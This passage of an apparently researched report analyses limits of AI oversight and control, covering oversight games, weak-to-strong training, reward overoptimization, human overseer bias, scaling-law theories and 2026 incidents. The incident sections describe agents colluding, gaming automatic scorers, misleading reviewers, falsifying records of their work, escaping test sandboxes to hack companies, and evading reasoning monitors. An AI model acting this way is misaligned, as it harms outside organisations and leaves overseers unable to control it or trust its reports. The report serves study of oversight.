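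Engels and colleagues tested models with general scores between 1103 and 1377, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to the ChatGPT-4o of early 2025. A gap of 400 is larger than that whole range. The percentages come from extending straight lines beyond the data and assuming that the trends don't plateau. The team also tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps from those.

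The calculation treats the steps as independent, but they may not be. If the first overseer misses a flaw in the second, the second may miss the same flaw in the third. The calculation also makes a bigger assumption, that an opponent who loses the game can then be trusted to oversee the next system. A win shows only that the overseer caught or stopped that opponent once.

Some features of the games make oversight look too easy. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and the debaters always opposed each other, while advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Other features make oversight look too hard. In the code game, the overseer can only inspect the program, while a company can also restrict what the program can access and stop it when something goes wrong. The models were also playing a role as instructed, and a model that describes an escape well may be unable to carry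 one out. The direction of the curves in each game is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers

An older line of research asks whether a weak overseer can train a stronger system well, even if it cannot check all of its work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

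share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 60% and recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by how much depended on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. Larger students recovered a larger share.
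- On chess puzzles, the share fell as the student grew, and with the smallest teachers it was close to zero.
- When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

The last task is the closest to overseeing a chatbot, since developers use such predictions as rewards in training.

Some simple changes helped. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised the typical share on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap. In chess, training through two models of intermediate size also helped. This is some evidence for oversight in steps, but the method helped little on language questions and not at all on people's preferences.

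Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may be easier than the real problem. Their large models had already been trained on plenty of human text showing human-level performance, so a weak teacher only had to draw out abilities the models already had. No comparable text showing superhuman performance exists for a future system to learn from. A future system may also be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, and so learn to repeat their mistakes.

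Later theory explains part of the results. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, in an idealised case, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof therefore guarantees no gain for a student that can reproduce all of its teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and what the training rewards, and advises against training too long on weak labels.

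In 2026, AI systems worked on the oversight problem themselves. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days on the best earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. Copies of Claude then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The experiment also measured progress against a known ceiling, which people overseeing a superhuman system would not have.

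### Pushing an imperfect reward too far

Developers often train a model against a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate each answer. The predictions are imperfect, so a model optimized hard enough against them ends up exploiting their errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true ratings and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

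They tested two ways of pursuing the imitation reward. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other way was RL. In both, they measured how far the model's answers had moved from its original ones by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward R followed

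best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly exploitation of errors pulls it down. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with the number of answers. The team chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, a divergence of about 6. They then tested it on up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

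With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true reward of 0.90 and the best of 1,000 gives 1.25, but the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. The imitation reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that would see steady improvement.

Reward models withstood optimization better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Trained against the same reward model, models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence. A stronger system is therefore not necessarily harder to steer with a given reward, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

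*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, still overoptimize, and that the RL formula fits them too.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. If K is the divergence that the developer allows and P is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

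√min(log P, K)

Once the divergence K exceeds log P, where P is the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no gain and risks making the model worse. Each additional unit of safe divergence therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the safe divergence but raises the gain by only about 41%.

The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, but the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences and models of up to 4 billion parameters learned from them. If stronger systems optimise harder for their rewards, the amount of feedback needed to keep them behaving as intended will grow exponentially,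 and human feedback is slow and expensive to collect.

### Random and systematic errors

Errors are also harder to catch when a model makes them consistently. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right. The first always answers one of two questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the other. The second gets each question right half the time, and its wrong answers vary. Asking the second model each question many times and taking the most common answer removes most of its errors, but doing the same with the first model removes none.

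Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

A larger share of a model's errors was random when it reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Harder questions also take longer, but the pattern remained among answers to the same question.

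Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors, both systematic and random. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error in proportion to their number but left the systematic part unchanged. An agent acting in the world often cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo the first one.

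Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. That would probably make deliberate evasion less of a threat, since a system that can't pursue a goal consistently through a long task couldn't do so through a long scheme either. But they tested tasks with known right answers, where they saw little risk of training models towards the wrong goal. Where the training goal is wrong, as in the reward experiments, they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

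In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper calls this randomness "incoherence" and then shifts to the word's everyday meaning. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that the term had caused confusion, because they had measured only whether errors were consistent across repeated attempts. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the authors, still expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

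The random share also doesn't measure the amount of either kind of error. Even if almost all of a model's errors are random, the few systematic ones could matter a great deal.

Systematic errors are especially problematic when one AI checks another. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Suppose a system errs on 5% of tasks and its monitor misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, errors get through on 0.5% of tasks. If half of the errors come from a blind spot that the monitor shares, and it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, errors get through on 2.75% of tasks. A more capable monitor may therefore catch less than its test scores suggest.

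### When the overseer is a person

Human overseers have their own biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 participants answered difficult questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

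In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, some with guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even in the wrong ones.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging because people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people's own knowledge probably explained part of the gain. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Participants could have gained much of the benefit by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model, without spotting any flawed arguments.

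That benefit shrinks as models improve. Suppose people know the answers to 30% of the questions a model gets wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, their knowledge adds 12 percentage points to accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, their knowledge adds 1.5, and in practice less, because people would recognise a smaller share of the remaining errors. Trusting the model also works better on average as it improves, although someone who always trusts it catches none of its errors.

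### From a rate to a limit

None of these experiments found a capability at which control ends. They found that oversight weakens with the gap between overseer and system, at a rate that varies from task to task. The rate becomes a limit only when somebody decides how much failure is acceptable. In the Elo formula, an overseer needs the following advantage within a game:

| Required success rate | Advantage needed |
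| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 382 points |
| 99% | 798 points |
| 99.99% | 1,600 points |

Suppose that an overseer has an 800-point Elo advantage over an equally capable system, and that this advantage shrinks by one point for every point by which the system is more capable. If oversight has to succeed 90% of the time, the overseer can handle systems up to 418 points above it, but if it has to succeed 99% of the time, it can handle only systems no more capable than itself. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear power, where the US requires the frequency of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. A similar standard for oversight failures would limit the overseer to systems at least 800 points below it.

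The limit also depends on how capable the overseer is. If trusted overseers gain 100 points, the capability they can oversee rises by 100 points. How fast the limit rises (s in the formula for the width of the range) therefore depends largely on how fast people can build overseers they have good reason to trust.

Oversight also has to succeed repeatedly. If any one failure would end control permanently, the chance of keeping control shrinks with each test, as an agent's chance of completing a long task without error shrinks with each step. If a new generation of systems arrives every four months and there is one decisive test for each, an overseer that succeeds 90% of the time has a 50% chance of having failed after a little over two years. At a 99% success rate, it takes 23 years to reach the same chance of failure.

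Control could still reach a sharper limit if overseers stop improving while the systems they oversee continue to, or if a system begins to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may no longer hold in the second case, since none of the models they tested was capable enough to try this.

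## What the systems deployed in 2026 show about usefulness and control

In the oversight games, models from early 2025 and before played invented roles. By the second half of 2026, much stronger systems were doing real alignment research, and some had broken into real companies' computers. These cases are messier than experiments, but they are more direct evidence of where current systems stand relative to the usefulness threshold and the manageability limit.

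### Alignment research that a computer can score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has more promising research directions than people to pursue them. In their experiment, copies of Claude outdid two human researchers at training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The problems were ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying harmful requests that a user has disguised.

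For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and checked the score before trying again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closed.

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so doing badly on one benchmark sharply lowered a method's score. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 54% but the geometric mean is only 19%. A separate program scored the methods, so the agents never saw the test questions. Another copy of Claude read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

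Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, their top method also improved results on a benchmark they had not worked on, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents scored about 150 methods. They add that picking the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three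 points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

Anthropic's figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers, also need caution because the researchers' figure is an average across their ideas. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The stronger finding is that an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. This supports Christiano's expectation that AI could help with alignment well before it surpassed people, at least on problems where more attempts lead to better answers.

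The team also tried a small version of the plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher than Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lead of less than two months at the recent rate of progress. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that judged its work, and the team did not test whether the gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

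Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitor could catch the cheating because the agents wrote their intentions into their reasoning, which future models may not do.

The work first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

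### Research that needs judgment

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

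The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budgets unspent.

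AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. This weakens the hope that easy checking is enough, because the agents had the criticism and could not use it well.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Before seeing any results, 12 of the project's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would be good enough to accept, so the outcome was not very surprising. Nearly all of them wrongly expected the engineering to fail.

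*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful outcome than a bad conference paper that somebody competent rejects. Much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to supervise, so AI-produced work could look convincing and contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

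### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early coverage, such as Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), described a single agent. Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 700 had taken part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research.

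About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined to help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly took part.

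Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have understated the danger. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained false records of what the agent had done. The cases the investigators found were small trials, but monitors depend on these records, so more extensive falsification would threaten oversight.

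Several features of the test made the attack more likely. About 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards for the test. The attack therefore does not show what customers' agents would do. But OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May, so the test's poor design cannot fully explain the agents' behavior.

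Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol in their investigation to read the transcripts, which they could not have done without it in their six days at OpenAI. Sol made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had lied to them, since the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol was clearly useful for searching a huge number of records, but people still needed to check its judgments about them, and the investigators often had no time to do so.

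### Other escapes from tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests from 23 July. It found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during exercises that should have been isolated (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). One model reached a live database, another published malicious software that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

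Some of these tests rely on contractors. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) describes how Irregular, which builds simulated networks for testing models, left some of those networks connected to the real internet and did not disclose the scale of the problem.

The next known case, in October, came from outside the large developers. A security researcher's AI tool left its test environment and copied customer data from WorkOS, a US technology company, which noticed after five days because its systems were under unusually heavy load. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) relays the researcher's account that this was an accident and that he deleted the data. One researcher has far fewer safeguards than a large company, so the manageability limit is lower for individuals.

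### A critical model, two pauses and a withheld release

OpenAI's first response to the July attack included pausing frontier training and shifting resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

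Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. This is an example of AI labour raising the manageability limit. However, OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

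OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. The model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, as Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

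GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra and in some ways harder to oversee. It exploited recently disclosed browser flaws to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It is also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports its work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault, although the comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show whether GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 is worse. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He expects such monitoring will soon be of little use where it matters most.

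To compensate, OpenAI tightened the limits on risky cyber requests. It concedes that this restricts some legitimate research and makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Safeguards can therefore raise the usefulness threshold along with the manageability limit. Suppose new safeguards triple the effective compute at the limit, but useful work now requires a model with twice the effective compute. The ratio of the limit to the threshold then grows only 1.5-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the range lasts about two months longer, compared with almost six if the threshold had not risen.

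### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

These cases don't show how often systems escape control. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. Nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without trouble. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but few of those incidents have been described publicly in any detail.

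The companies also largely decide what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the dates that the METR and Redwood investigators could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic found its breaches only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. A developer that has reported nothing may have better safeguards or may not have looked yet.

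Most of the failures also happened when testers asked models to hack and sometimes removed the models' safeguards, which makes ordinary use look more dangerous than it is. The record can also understate the danger, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and a well-hidden failure would not be recorded.

### Has the limit been passed, or can it be moved?

One interpretation is that systems have begun to pass the limit of manageability for some tasks while remaining below the threshold of usefulness for others. The models of mid-2026 could sustain a complicated attack for days but could not produce an acceptable research paper in six days. We would expect this unevenness if skills improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check success. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face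 attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

On the other reading, people built bad tests and can build better ones. Impossible tasks, missing safeguards and accidental internet connections all have known fixes, and OpenAI repaired a good deal in 11 days. In one outside evaluation, GPT-6.2 failed all 15 of the hardest challenges, which had fully protected targets, so good defences still stop these systems, at least at the budgets evaluators tried.

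The repairs are evidence for this second view, but they deal mainly with what agents can reach and do not explain why so many agents cheated. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies address the cause. The August investigation covered neither question. It is also unclear how many holes remain. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

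Both readings can be true of the same events, because the limit depends on the safeguards in force. In July, OpenAI's safeguards could not control the agents, but people could eventually stop them, and better safeguards then raised the limit. The readings differ on whether safeguards can improve as fast as the systems' capabilities. Developers could test this by repeating OpenAI's escape exercise with every new model. The safeguards are improving faster than the systems if each generation needs more time and compute to escape. But if new models find new ways out as fast as engineers close the old ones, the systems are already at the limit, and each repair works only until the next model arrives.

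## Why some researchers expect scaling to continue indefinitely, and why others do not

Fixes to safeguards last longer if models stop improving, but many researchers see no reason why models should stop. Some base this view on theories of why scaling works, and others on how often people have wrongly predicted its end. A theory that explains the scaling curve might help researchers predict where it will break, which they can't do just by fitting a curve to the data.

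### Learning a surface in finer detail

Passages of text can differ in thousands of ways, but only some of those differences help predict the next word. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that a network reduces its data to d independent features, and that a larger network models those features in finer detail.

In their simplest version, the network divides the space of features into small regions and fits a flat approximation to the right answer in each. If the regions have width s, there are s^(−d) of them, and the number of parameters N grows in the same proportion. The error within a region shrinks as s². The loss depends on the square of the error, so it shrinks as s⁴, which gives

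L ∝ N^(−4/d)

With eight features, halving the width of every region takes 2^8, or 256, times as many parameters and cuts the loss sixteenfold. With 50 features, the same halving takes about 10^15 times as many. This would explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes, since a single halving can span fifteen orders of magnitude.

The prediction held when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks, where they could set the number of features themselves. It fits language less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies about 53 features, but measurements inside a GPT-type model gave at least 90. This difference does not contradict the theory, which strictly gives only the slowest rate at which loss should fall. But the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, which allows for a loss floor, would imply only 12 features, so the theory explains little about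 the slope for language.

Sharma and Kaplan expected the power law to end eventually, because a model with too little text starts to memorize it and randomness in the text sets a minimum loss. They also suggested that the data might be broad in some directions and very thin in others, like a pancake. Loss could then level off once a network had captured the broad directions, and fall again when a much larger network could capture the thin ones. It would be hard to tell during the plateau whether it was permanent.

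### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead. They assume that prediction breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which a network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most often useful ones first. The k-th skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A network with n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others, and adding up those cases gives

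L − E ∝ n^(−α)

where E is the loss floor. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the loss follows a power law in model size.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial data set of 500 subtasks to test this. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, at its own scale, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on a few tokens also fell suddenly, but the loss on most tokens fell at several different scales, perhaps because several skills helped to predict them.

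The model also predicts that the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for size. The published Chinchilla constants roughly fit this prediction, with a data exponent of 0.28 against a predicted 0.25. The replication's estimates contradict it, since the data exponent is 0.37 and the size exponent is 0.35. If the replication is right, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong for language.

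The derivation assumes an endless list of skills. If the list were finite, a network would eventually learn everything on it. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Maloney, Roberts and Sully worked out a similar case, in which a fixed number of hidden features generates all the data. The loss follows a power law as long as the hidden features far outnumber both the training examples and the parameters. Once there are more examples or more parameters than hidden features, the power law breaks down and performance levels off. No language-model experiment had reached that point by 2022, and Maloney and colleagues did not know how many hidden features natural text has.

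A shortage of text can end the process sooner. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated passes over the same text "do not create new rare skills". If a skill takes 1,000 different examples to learn and the text contains only 200, a model will not learn it with more compute.

Learning a rare skill, such as finding a step in an original proof, barely changes a model's average loss but may be worth more to a user than thousands of more common skills. On this theory, returns measured in loss shrink predictably, but the returns in usefulness could shrink, hold steady or grow.

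### Packing many features into few dimensions

A language model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. The model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, an active concept faintly activates others, and this interference causes errors. When many directions are spread out as evenly as possible, the square of the overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference.

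Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied small networks in which they could control how much features overlapped. When the networks represented only the common features, without overlap, the loss followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did. When all the features overlapped, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

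Four families of open language models also showed strong overlap, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 for width. But the measurements come from the models' output layer, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that they "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) had already derived an exponent of 1 for width from the behaviour of extremely wide networks. Because both theories predict the same exponent, the match with the data does not show which theory is right.

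Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, combines superposition with two other mechanisms. Most layers of a network do similar work, so extra layers reduce error mainly by averaging, in proportion to 1/ℓ for ℓ layers. Training also slows down as a model grows confident, because each correction gets smaller, and the remaining error falls only as the cube root of training time τ. The full formula is

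L = L₀ + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3)

where L₀ is the loss floor and a, b and c are constants. In about 200 of the Chinchilla runs, the fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for the amount of text, close to the predicted 1, 1 and 1/3. If a developer balances all three, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6), where C is compute. Halving it then takes 64 times the compute, within the range of 50 to 90 times that the Chinchilla formulas give.

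Liu concludes that the three terms "will not plateau at non-zero values at any finite scale". Of these theories, Liu's comes closest to the claim that returns never end, but it covers only the part of the loss above the floor and depends on the mechanisms staying the same. For example, if a model's width matched the number of features it needed, the overlap could disappear and that term would reach zero. Liu found no sign of this in current models.

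He also estimates how much improved designs could help. If layers divided the work instead of averaging, and training no longer slowed down, the loss above the floor might fall as C^(−1/2), so halving it would take only four times the compute. He presents this as the most optimistic case, and nobody has built such a model.

### Is the cause in the text or in the network?

Liu attributes the exponents mainly to network design. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a more popular view, that the power laws already exist in the data. By Zipf's law, for example, the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often.

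*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law for a model's loss from word frequencies. Rare words are so numerous that a longer text keeps introducing new ones (Heaps' law). If the information in a text also grows as a power of its length (Hilberg's hypothesis), limits on data, parameters and compute produce the scaling law. On this account, returns continue as long as more text adds new information.

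Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for data by measuring how fast the correlation between two tokens in the text fades with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of training two kinds of model on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

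Which account is right determines how developers can change the slope. They can do so by choosing different text if the slope comes from the text, but only by designing a new network if it comes from the network. Researchers could test this by training one design on several kinds of text with very different statistics and checking whether the slopes differ as Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts.

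### Why the loss floor is not a ceiling at human ability

Training on text written mostly by people does not necessarily limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. In 2023 Yudkowsky gave the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them.

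There are about 400 million ten-digit primes, so a model that cannot factor has a loss of about ln(400 million), or 20, on the first prime. A model that can factor has a loss of ln(2), or 0.7, because it only has to guess which of the two primes comes first. The lowest possible loss on this text is therefore far below what an unaided human reader could achieve.

Ordinary text contains milder cases. A scientist has to run an experiment to learn the result, but a model that has read only the description of the method must predict it. In an example from Michaud and colleagues, predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists takes a good knowledge of physics.

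In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far less capable than people at most work. A model that reaches human-level loss therefore doesn't necessarily have human-level ability at other tasks.

The floor limits what pretraining can teach. A skill that never helps predict the text does not lower the loss, so training does not favour it. Training on prediction also rewards a model for imitating people's weaknesses. The most likely continuation of a beginner's essay contains a beginner's mistakes, so developers need further training to get a model to show its full ability.

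A model whose loss is near the floor can still have a lot to learn. If its loss is 0.1 nats per token above the floor, a perfect predictor would assign an average 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^43 (e^100) times as high as the model does. The fitted floor may also be higher than the true one, because it can include errors that no network of the same design can avoid, such as failing to factor a huge number in one step.

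### The record of failed predictions

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 2020, after GPT-3 appeared, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that ever larger networks would develop more sophisticated behaviour without fundamentally new ideas.

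People who predicted that scaling would stop producing gains have a poor record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, although his complaint that larger models would remain unreliable has held up better than the claim in his title. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that new models at the leading companies had improved less than their developers had hoped. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that "there is no wall", and the following month OpenAI announced o3, a large improvement in reasoning.

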